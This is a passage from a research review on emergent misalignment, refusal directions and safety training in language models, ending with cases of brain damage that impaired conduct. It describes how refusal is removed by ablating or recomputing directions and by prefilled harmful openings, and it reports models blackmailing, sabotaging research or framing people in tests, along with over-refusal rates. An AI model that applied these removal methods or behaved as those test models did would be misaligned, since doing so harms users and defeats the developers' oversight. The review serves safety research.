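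In the reverse test, Nadaf injected the persona signal into the original model, which had received no bad training. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size caused no misalignment at any dose.

Projecting the subspace out *after* bad training was much less effective, removing only about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The subspace thus seems necessary for the misalignment to form in this model, but not for all of its later expression. The remaining misalignment might arise through other routes, or projection after training might just be a weaker intervention.

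Nadaf also tried to stop the weights from changing along the subspace during training, which made no difference. Misalignment was 26.6% with this restriction and 26.7% without it. Training can evidently turn the signal up through weight changes that don't point along it. (These runs trained fewer of the model's matrices, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.)

### What prevention cost

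Before running the main experiment, Nadaf set a requirement that the model's narrow trained behavior, giving bad advice, stay within five percentage points of its original level. The score for that behavior instead fell from 0.902 to 0.000.

Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence that the narrow and broad behavior are inseparable, because both scores come from the judge's alignment ratings. If an intervention raised the rating of every answer to 90, broad misalignment and the narrow bad behavior would both drop to zero, regardless of how the network had stored them. The same problem affects a more encouraging result, in which a model fine-tuned on harmless data kept a perfect score under the projection.

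The drop from 27.7% to 0.0% shows that the projection prevents misalignment, but not that it does so without a loss of capability. Giving reckless advice isn't a useful capability, and Nadaf didn't test this model on mathematics, coding or the portrayal of characters, which would have been needed to find out whether the projection damaged something useful.

A separate experiment did find an effect specific to the directions it targeted. Nadaf identified eight directions in the weights that published misaligned models had in common, then prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along them. Nadaf measured the log-probability the model gives to a misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives to an aligned one. The constraint lowered this margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random constraint. When Nadaf treated related questions as a group, the effect was just short of statistical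 significance (p = 0.052). The share of answers the judge rated as misaligned fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

Along with this small benefit, the model lost much of its ability to play a capable villain on request. Its score on a similar margin fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under the random constraint. Playing a villain is a capability that is useful to novelists and to people who test AI systems. In this experiment, it seems to have depended on some of the same weight directions as the misaligned disposition.

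### Three failed edits after training

A defender might prefer to let training run normally and cut out the bad disposition afterward. Nadaf tried three ways of doing this.

Nadaf tried to remove a model's standing disposition to be bad while keeping its ability to portray badness. Nadaf extracted a direction for the disposition, subtracted the part it shared with the ability to depict a bad author, and ablated the rest. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than the ability to portray it. The ability fell slightly more, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the test may have been too weak to detect a real separation.

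Another edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes in three published misaligned models. It didn't reduce broad misalignment in any of them, which is unsurprising because the component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

In the last edit, Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the weights that write to the residual stream. The same injected dose still pushed the edited model back into misalignment as it did an unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the space that the edit had supposedly cleared.

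The three failures aren't independent, because all of the edits converted activation directions into weight directions in the same simple way. The resulting weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf never tried editing the eight shared weight directions after training. The results therefore show that a plausible kind of edit doesn't work, but they are weak evidence that no edit could work.

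Other groups have also had trouble removing the control during training. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a smaller Qwen model away from its misaligned persona during fine-tuning and saw misalignment rise from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to the optimizer compensating for the subtraction. This fits the reasoning behind preventative steering, which adds the bad trait's vector instead.

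### Whether the subspace explains the original finding

Nadaf's subspace existed before the bad training, but that doesn't prove the model was inferring something about the author of the training data. The best test of that idea is Betley and colleagues' comparison between insecure code and the same code in an educational setting.

Nadaf found that, in 69% of 75 groups of questions, the first training update on insecure code raised the misalignment margin more than the first update on educational code did. But the difference was only about 7% of the increase the two shared, and ordinary chat data raised the margin more than insecure code did.

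After full training, the difference did not appear in the models' answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on educational code. If anything, this reverses the original result. Nadaf's strong findings about prevention and injection come from models that gave bad advice, not from the code experiment that made emergent misalignment famous.

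Nadaf ran all the experiments on one model, trained with low-rank adapters. The model had already been through post-training, so the experiments can't show whether the persona subspace came from pretraining. A pretraining origin is plausible, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors appeared very early in OLMo-3's pretraining.

### How common the effect is

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but had much less success with open models. They trained 12 open models separately on insecure and secure code, with two random seeds each, and compared the results on 240 prompts. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were clearly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code with both seeds. Three others showed the effect with one seed.

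Bad advice triggers misalignment more reliably. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned by the same measure. Some of that misalignment may not be emergent, since many of the test prompts were about harm and safety, which are close to the training topic.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this problem by removing test questions from the same field as the training data. They trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each one, they calculated

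shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model was deceptive 20% of the time before training and 60% afterward, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Training on good answers to the same prompts produced shifts near zero.

They also tested whether the models had simply become less competent, which can look like misalignment. A false answer may come from deception or from lost knowledge.

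| Model | Average shift toward bad behavior | Change in capability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 |

Capability here is the average score on three tests covering science questions, grade-school math and following instructions. Capability loss may account for part of Ministral's very high score, but it can't explain the shifts in Qwen3 8B or Gemma 3 12B, whose capability scores rose slightly. The results are also harder to interpret because all eight models gave incoherent answers more often after training, and Domingues and colleagues scored behavior only on the coherent answers.

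Some models were much more susceptible than others, but susceptibility had no clear relation to size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two most recent models barely changed on average, although deception rose considerably in Gemma 4. The adapters may have missed much of Qwen3.8's network, because most of its layers don't use ordinary attention.

### Whether there is one direction

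In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a shared misalignment direction. They extracted directions from models fine-tuned on different data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.04).

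Ablating a direction taken from another model could increase misalignment. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

Much of the difference may come from format. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the rewritten data caused about half as much misalignment on average. They also found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern, so emergent misalignment isn't well described as a complete switch to an evil character.

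This limits what we can conclude from Nadaf's evidence for a common structure. Nadaf found that three misaligned models shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But all three were trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and Li and colleagues also found strong similarity among models trained on advice.

Models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 0.20. So a shared control may influence how misaligned a model becomes overall, while other features determine whether it mainly lies, flatters or discriminates.

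### Response length and quick recovery

Misaligned models can seem easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice worked nearly as well, but it left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found an even faster recovery. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the safe training seemed to protect it against the second round of risky advice.

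But their safe answers were much longer than their risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared and the model became misaligned again. They conclude that both misalignment and recovery are highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Nadaf points out in reply that Rao and colleagues had generated the long answers themselves for the recovery phase, so length doesn't explain why risky advice caused misalignment initially. The length effect does cast doubt on other reports of quick recovery that didn't control for it.

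Rao and colleagues also found that misaligned models' responses to plainly harmful requests barely changed. The models misbehaved mostly when answering innocent questions. Refusal can therefore stay nearly the same while a model's broader values change, which makes it risky to draw conclusions about one from experiments on the other.

### Learning the narrow lesson alone

If good values and the narrow task used completely separate parts of a network, the network should be able to learn the task without changing its values. This is often possible when the task is writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last one that wasn't yet broadly misaligned. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the coding task.

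With medical advice, by contrast, broad misalignment appeared early, and none of the models reached 90% of the narrow task without it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with risky financial advice in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They varied how the learning rate changed during training, but no run learned the advice equally well and stayed clearly better aligned. They searched only a small part of the possible settings, so a better solution may exist. Soligo and colleagues (2026) report that training reaches the broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrow one and that the broad solution is more stable, which suggests why a better solution would be hard to find.

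The contrast between code and advice makes sense because insecure code can result from carelessness or serve as an example someone needs, while giving reckless medical advice is itself a way of treating people badly. A narrow task and broad values may therefore look entangled partly because the task itself expresses those values.

### Bad values with skills intact

Despite these doubts, much of the evidence holds up. Training on bad advice in one field makes many models behave badly in others, while training on good advice does not, and several groups have strengthened and weakened the effect by manipulating directions inside the network. There is less support for the claims that a single direction controls the effect regardless of the training data, or that training on insecure code reliably produces it in models of any size.

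The remaining evidence counts against the strongest version of the coupling view. Training on a few thousand examples can make a model behave much worse in general while barely changing its math and science scores. By the definition of separability used for refusal, good conduct in some models is therefore separable from those skills. But the good and bad characters may still draw on the same knowledge, as a doctor and a poisoner do.

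The benchmarks may also miss the capability most likely to suffer, the ability to play different characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) asked models to answer questionnaires as 100 different characters. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings for 73% of its answers, up from 19% before. After training on secure code, the figure was 48%. Answers also became less consistent when the same character answered the same question repeatedly. None of the four models tested had a statistically detectable loss on MMLU, but the test used only 228 questions and could have missed a loss of a few points.

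Costa and Vicente also found that in one of the models, Qwen3 235B, activations for different characters varied along fewer dimensions after the insecure-code training. Nadaf's weight constraint, which was meant to prevent misalignment, also damaged the portrayal of a character. If broad values are entangled with any particular capability, the most likely candidate so far is the ability to represent different kinds of people.

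## How the training method changes where safety sits

If the timing view is right, refusal is easy to remove from most models because developers teach it late, and teaching safety earlier should tie it more closely to a model's skills. Researchers have tried teaching it earlier, training models on written reasons for refusing, and making them practice refusing without their usual refusal direction.

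### Safety in the first few words

Ordinary safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues described this in 2025 as shallow alignment. They measured it with KL divergence, which gives the distance between two models' predictions at one position in a reply:

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

Here p(w) is the safety-trained model's probability for the next token w, q(w) is the probability from the model without safety training, and the sum runs over all tokens. If the safety-trained model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 95% of the time and the other model does so 10% of the time, D is about 2.0, counting only refusing and not refusing. If a harmful reply is already under way and the two models would break it off at the next word with probabilities of 3% and 2%, D is only about 0.002. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes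 the finding by Qi's group that safety training changes the early tokens far more than the later ones.

A model chooses each token based on the ones before it. If it starts to answer a harmful request 2% of the time, and continues in 90% of those cases, it gives a harmful reply 1.8% of the time. But anyone running the model can write the first words of the reply for it, which raises the rate to 90%. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern in tests by Xie and colleagues, answering 2.4% of harmful requests normally and 86.8% when its reply already began with harmful text.

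How far refusal extends into a reply is different from how deeply it is built into the network. Qi's group had proposed training models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 this way, attacks that supplied a harmful opening worked only 3.0% of the time, but ablating the refusal direction still worked 77.7% of the time. The model had learned to refuse later in the reply, but it still relied on one direction to do so.

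### Imitation, reasons and preferences

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) compares training methods more directly. The researchers used three methods to teach each of three base models (Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) to refuse: imitation of good replies, imitation of replies that also explained why the request was safe or harmful, and preference optimization. GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

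They then tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, most of them disguised, and on harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
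| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Preference optimization | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Training by plain imitation did worst on almost every measure. Llama trained this way answered about a third of the harmful requests and refused more than half of the harmless ones, so it seems to have reacted more to alarming words than to harm. Role-play prompts got past this training 65% of the time. Adding reasons to the training made all three models safer on StrongREJECT and less likely to refuse harmless requests, especially Gemma.

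Adding reasoning to imitation helped much less on a second set of 2,000 jailbreaks. Llama answered 47.8% of them after plain imitation, 45.3% after imitation with reasoning, and 21.8% after preference optimization.

Preference optimization used different data from the two kinds of imitation, which both used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference optimization needs a good and a bad reply for every prompt, so the researchers built a separate set of 11,179 prompts from the source of the safety prompts. That set apparently had far more safety examples and none of the ordinary prompts. Some of the method's advantage on harmful requests, and some of its over-refusal, may therefore come from the data rather than the method itself. Comparing the two kinds of imitation is fairer because they used the same prompts.

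### What reasoning data spread out

The researchers also measured how strongly each layer represented the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They took the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of prompt and divided its length by the average length of the activations in that layer, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. A difference of length 5 among activations of length 50 scores 0.1, while a difference of length 8 among activations of length 160 scores 0.05.

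When Llama and Qwen were trained with plain imitation or preference optimization, this signal rose to a peak through the network and then declined. When they were trained with reasoning, it rose gradually and never peaked sharply. This is the study's best evidence that a training method can spread refusal across the network. Gemma fits this pattern less well, because its signal after reasoning training was strongest in two separate groups of layers.

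But a signal can be present in many layers while few components control the outcome. To look for control, the researchers ran a model on a harmful prompt, swapped in one component's activations from a harmless prompt, and measured how far the model's preference for refusing moved:

effect = (preference after the swap − preference on the harmful prompt) / (preference on the harmless prompt − preference on the harmful prompt)

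An effect of 1 means the single swap made the model respond as it would to the harmless prompt. A negative effect means the swap pushed the model further toward refusing.

In the Llama model trained with reasoning, one MLP near the end of the network had an effect of 0.90. No such component dominated after preference optimization, where smaller effects were spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, reasoning training left one late MLP that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.36. So the method that spread the signal most evenly over layers also produced the most lopsided control in Llama. (A late component may look decisive partly because it is close to the output, where the model picks its opening words.)

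Written reasoning might protect refusal in another way, because a model that has written that a request is harmful can read those words when it answers. The judgment is then no longer stored only as a vector at the end of the prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons at length, also kept refusing when Reblitz-Richardson removed a direction taken from the end of the prompt. In the examples in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Gemma wrote out its reasoning even for harmless requests, while Llama often skipped it. This difference might help explain why over-refusal almost vanished in Gemma but not in Llama, although Qwen always reasoned and still refused 24% of harmless requests.

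### Three aims that no method met together

The researchers wanted safety training to avoid concentrating refusal in a few components, preserve capability, and let developers correct mistakes, such as over-refusal, with small, local edits. None of the three methods achieved all of these goals. Reasoning made the models slower and more expensive to run because they deliberated even over easy questions, and preference optimization left all three models refusing about a third of harmless requests.

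The first and third aims conflict almost by definition. If a small edit can correct refusal, a similar edit can probably weaken it. In the preference-trained Gemma, steering gently away from refusal cut over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, while jailbreak success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. A developer would welcome that result, but it also means that steering along one direction can change how this model refuses.

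Capability seems to have depended more on the model than on the training method. When the researchers steered each model toward refusal and asked it 200 MMLU questions, Llama's score collapsed whichever way it had learned to refuse.

| Llama-3.1 8B, MMLU questions | No steering | Moderate steering | Stronger steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.5% | 16.5% | 0.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 31.5% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
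| Preference optimization | 28.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Gemma's scores hardly changed after any of the three methods, even at twice the highest strength in the table. Qwen's scores changed more than Gemma's but less than the third model's. The timing view can't easily explain these differences, because all three models learned to refuse at the same stage, from similar data.

Llama's score of zero doesn't show that it lost knowledge, though. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must have stopped giving usable answers. The smaller differences in these scores are unreliable, since two runs of the preference-trained Qwen without steering gave 49.5% and 57.0%. The researchers attribute that gap to the software they used for steering. They also didn't report how the base models did on these questions, so we can't tell how much each kind of training lowered performance.

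### Safety from the start of pretraining

All of these methods add safety to a finished base model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text that the base model learns from. They scored web text for harmfulness, and another model rewrote moderately harmful passages as explanations, lessons or conversations that put the facts in context. For example, a web page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The worst passages became dialogues in which someone declines a harmful request and says why, and then short essays on the ethics of the same subjects.

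The researchers also put a special tag at random points in unsafe training text, so the model learns to predict the tag when content is turning harmful. While the model writes, a program can look ahead and drop the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. Every model then went through the same kind of post-training, including refusal training, and afterward refused nearly every harmful request. The models began to differ when the researchers trained them a little further on grade-school math, with nothing harmful in the data.

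| Pretraining text | Attack success after the math training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with tags | 8.4% |

Adding material about harm to the training data improved safety, but just filtering out harmful material made it slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. Their explanation fits the evidence that refusal uses a representation of harm the model learned earlier.

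The safety-pretrained models did about as well as ordinary ones on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper is less clear about over-refusal. It mentions a modest loss of helpfulness in its introduction but reports none in its test of 300 harmless requests.

One comparison comes close to showing that timing matters. After the math training, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time when the tag had been in the pretraining text, and about 30% when the researchers had introduced it only in fine-tuning. But pretraining is also far longer than fine-tuning, so the tag appeared many more times in the first model's training. Separating timing from quantity would require giving two models the same amount of safety text, one early in training and the other late.

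Math training also damages refusal only by accident, whereas a person trying to remove refusal aims at it directly.

### Removing refusal from safety-pretrained models

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tried direct removal on six of these models and four unrelated ones. They computed a refusal direction for each model, ablated it, and compared the model's replies to 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after. GPT-5 judged whether each reply was a refusal.

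The edit reduced refusals least in the model trained with the full recipe of filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags, which refused most harmful prompts both before and after. The edit also had a fairly small effect on models whose recipe included rewriting and either tags or refusals. The model trained with only filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful prompts before the edit but answered many of them afterward, so a high initial refusal rate evidently doesn't mean that refusals will survive an edit.

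This is the most direct support so far for the timing view, because the models were the same size and differed mainly in their pretraining text. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal through the model's representations. They inferred this spread from the failure of the edit rather than measuring it, and the edit could have failed for other reasons.

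The researchers used the same extraction procedure for every model, without checking that adding the direction caused refusals. Removing the direction had no effect on Qwen3, an unrelated model that hadn't been through safety pretraining of this kind. Yet Yoon and colleagues worked with a Qwen3 model from which someone had removed refusal. The most likely explanation is that the edit failed to remove the mechanism behind refusal in Qwen3, and it may have failed in the safety-pretrained model too.

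The sample was also small. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That many prompts can reveal a collapse in refusals, but can't rank two training recipes that both preserved them. Models with 1.7 billion parameters are small by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

Counting refusals may be the wrong test for this kind of training, because much of the added text taught the models to discuss dangerous subjects responsibly. If an edited model stopped refusing but answered with a warning and some history, the judge would have counted a loss of refusal, even though the more important part of the training was still working. Scoring how harmful the replies were would have shown whether this happened.

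### Practicing refusal without the refusal direction

Xie and colleagues tried to build in resistance late, by fine-tuning models that already refused. They computed a model's refusal direction r, then trained the model to refuse while they ablated r at random layers and tokens:

h' = h − QM(r·h)r

Q is 1 if a layer is chosen for ablation and 0 otherwise, and M works the same way for each token within that layer. Each is 1 with probability p, so at p = 0.5, r is ablated at about a quarter of all layer and token combinations. Because r is not always available, the model has to learn another way to refuse.

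In Llama 3 8B, refusal training with random ablation lowered the success rate of ablation attacks from 92.5% to 0.2%. The MMLU score barely changed, going from 63.8 to 63.6. GSM8K fell from 75.4 to 72.4, but it fell further, to 70.5, with ordinary refusal training on the same data, so the random ablation probably didn't cause the drop. The model got worse at open-ended conversation, falling from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10 on a standard test.

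Protection increased sharply between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. In a separate set of runs, ablation worked 73.5% of the time at p = 0.3, but only 3.3% at p = 0.5 and never at p = 0.7. Over-refusal rose from 20.0% without random ablation to 28.5% at p = 0.5 and 49.5% at p = 1.

Xie and colleagues ran two versions of the removal test that help show what the model learned to use in place of r. One ablated the direction computed from the original model, before any extra safety training. The other ablated the direction recomputed from the newly trained model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model then answered. It also includes two other defenses. Circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt its own activations when they become harmful, and latent adversarial training trains a model to behave safely while an opponent disturbs its activations.

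| Model and extra training | Original direction removed | New direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, random ablation | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, refusal examples only | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, circuit breaking | 7.9% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, random ablation | 0.0% | 36.9% |
| Gemma 7B, random ablation | 1.3% | 0.0% |

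In Llama 2, all three kinds of training made the old direction much less useful for removing refusal, and random ablation made it useless. But a new direction still worked, and even after random ablation it succeeded in more than a third of cases. So refusal had at least partly moved to the new direction instead of spreading out. Someone who tested only the old direction would have concluded that refusal was nearly impossible to remove.

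Latent adversarial training, which trains a model against disturbances inside the network, completely stopped attacks that supplied a harmful opening to the reply. But removing a single direction still defeated it 91% of the time, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily spread refusal across more directions.

Circuit breaking in Llama 3 gave the opposite pattern from Llama 2, with the old direction often working and the new one hardly working. The difference in means can miss a direction that the model still relies on, so the low figures for random ablation in Llama 3 and Gemma also call for caution. They show only that two particular directions no longer control refusal, and a better search might find a third that does.

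Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, which should in principle force refusal out of each new direction it moves to. But ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time, and they found that the recomputed directions were unstable.

### Reasons and character in Claude

These experiments used small open models and mostly measured refusal. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked at broader conduct in much larger models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their tests put the model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

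Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethics of the situation reduced it to about 3%. The AI acted well in both sets of examples, so most of the improvement came from the discussion of ethics.

Training on cases like the test improved test scores but did not reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits. Training on a very different set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, improved both. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well on the test's fictional dilemmas as roughly 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude revised its advice to fit the company's constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

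Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. This training came after ordinary pretraining but before the models learned to chat.

Kutasov and colleagues measured only behavior, so they can't tell whether good conduct has become part of how the model thinks or whether training strengthened a single direction that selects a conscientious character, much like a persona vector. Either could explain the broad and lasting improvement. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct was attached to a particular character, as the second explanation would predict.

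Their successes also aren't representative of alignment training as a whole. Lindsey (2026), from the same company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out, the good reasons they do write are weaker evidence about what controls their actions, and researchers will have to look at activations instead.

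### Entangled, or only better hidden

When an edit fails to remove refusal, we learn that refusal doesn't depend on whatever the edit changed, but not how much general capability the model would lose if refusal were removed.

The difficulty of removing refusal doesn't show whether it is entangled with other capabilities. Suppose that a model refuses if either of two signals is strong, and that no other skill uses them. Removing one signal has no effect because the other still triggers refusal. Yet refusal is completely separable, since removing both signals would end it without harming any other skill. In a second model, refusal depends on one signal that the model also needs for arithmetic. Refusal is easier to remove from this model because a single edit is enough, but it is entangled with arithmetic, which the same edit removes.

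Training with random ablation seems more likely to produce something like the first model, because it directly rewards having a backup but not making that backup useful for other tasks. The Llama 2 results fit this, since a new direction took over part of the old one's function. Safety pretraining has a better chance of producing real entanglement, because the model learns about harm and everything else together from the same text. But nobody has removed refusal from a model trained with the full recipe and then measured what else it lost. Agnihotri and colleagues did not test the general capability of their original or edited models.

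The same uncertainty affects comparisons between commercial releases. Young found that some newer models keep much more of their refusal behavior after an edit than their predecessors did. Their developers may have tied refusal more closely to other abilities, added backups, or moved refusal somewhere the usual methods don't cover.

An informative experiment would keep trying to remove the safety behavior after the first edit fails. Researchers could compute a new direction, remove several at once, or fine-tune the safety-pretrained model until it stops refusing, then compare how much skill it loses with how much an ordinary model loses under the same treatment. A larger loss in the safety-pretrained model would be evidence of entanglement. If both models lost equally little, early training would only have made the safety behavior harder to find.

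Pretraining can also make part of a model's capability easier to separate from the rest. In July 2026, Anthropic described a method called modular pretraining, which confines knowledge with both beneficial and dangerous uses to particular modules, so that developers can switch it on or off. What a model learns early may end up shared or isolated, depending on what the training rewards.

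## Preserved intelligence and impaired conduct after brain damage

Neurologists have described patients in whom brain damage ruined conduct but apparently did not lower intelligence. Most of them had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. People learn values and skills together, from the same parents, schools and mistakes, so these cases suggest that learning them together does not make them inseparable.

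### Patient EVR

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. Before his illness he was happily married, had two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a 2026 study. When he was 35, surgeons removed a large tumor, and the operation damaged the lower and inner sides of both frontal lobes.

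Afterward, EVR's intellect and memory were above average, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But within two years he went through several jobs and two divorces, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the original report on his finances. Despite warnings from family and friends, EVR put all his savings into a business with a man his old firm had fired, and he went bankrupt. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared menus and seating plans and drove to each place to see how busy it was.

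Eslinger and Damasio named the condition "acquired sociopathy". De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* that the name was meant to distinguish EVR, who had learned acceptable behavior and practiced it for most of his life, from people with lifelong psychopathy, who never learn it. The name makes him sound more dangerous than he was, though, because much of the harm he did was to himself.

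The case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker, is more famous but provides weaker evidence. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through his skull, and he became profane and unreliable. Intelligence tests didn't exist yet, so the claim that his mind was otherwise intact depends on brief descriptions from the time. Brain scans didn't exist either, so researchers had to reconstruct the damage long afterward.

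### Knowing the rules without following them

Adults with this kind of damage usually still know how people should behave. According to *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia*, damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, leaves knowledge of social norms intact. But the patients have trouble changing their behavior in response to feedback. In a reversal task, where the choice that used to win starts to lose, they understand the rules but adapt poorly.

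Damage can also alter some moral judgments but not others. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested six people with adult-onset damage to both sides of the vmPFC. Their IQs were 84, 91, 104, 106, 109 and 143 (the population average is 100). A neuropsychologist rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

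Everyone answered questions about 50 imaginary situations. In some, the proposed action was emotionally remote, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people toward one. The six patients answered these much as the others did. In another 21 situations the action was more personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Eight of the 21 cases were easy, and almost everyone in the comparison groups agreed on them. One involved abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The six patients rejected all eight actions too. They differed only on the 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people. Their odds of approving the action in these cases were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20% chance of approving (odds of 1 to 4), a patient's chance would be about 54%.

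Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as helping as many people as possible and not harming others. Those rules are enough in easy cases but conflict in hard ones. The patients seem to have lost the emotional reaction to doing harm that helps most people decide the hard cases.

The sample is tiny, and the difference from healthy people was barely statistically significant. Approving of a sacrifice that saves more lives also isn't necessarily a moral failing, since some philosophers defend it. The study therefore shows that brain damage can change one kind of moral judgment and spare others, but not that it can remove someone's values.

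### Damage in early childhood

Damage in infancy seems to have worse effects on conduct. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before the age of 16 months. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a 23-year-old man who had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumor.

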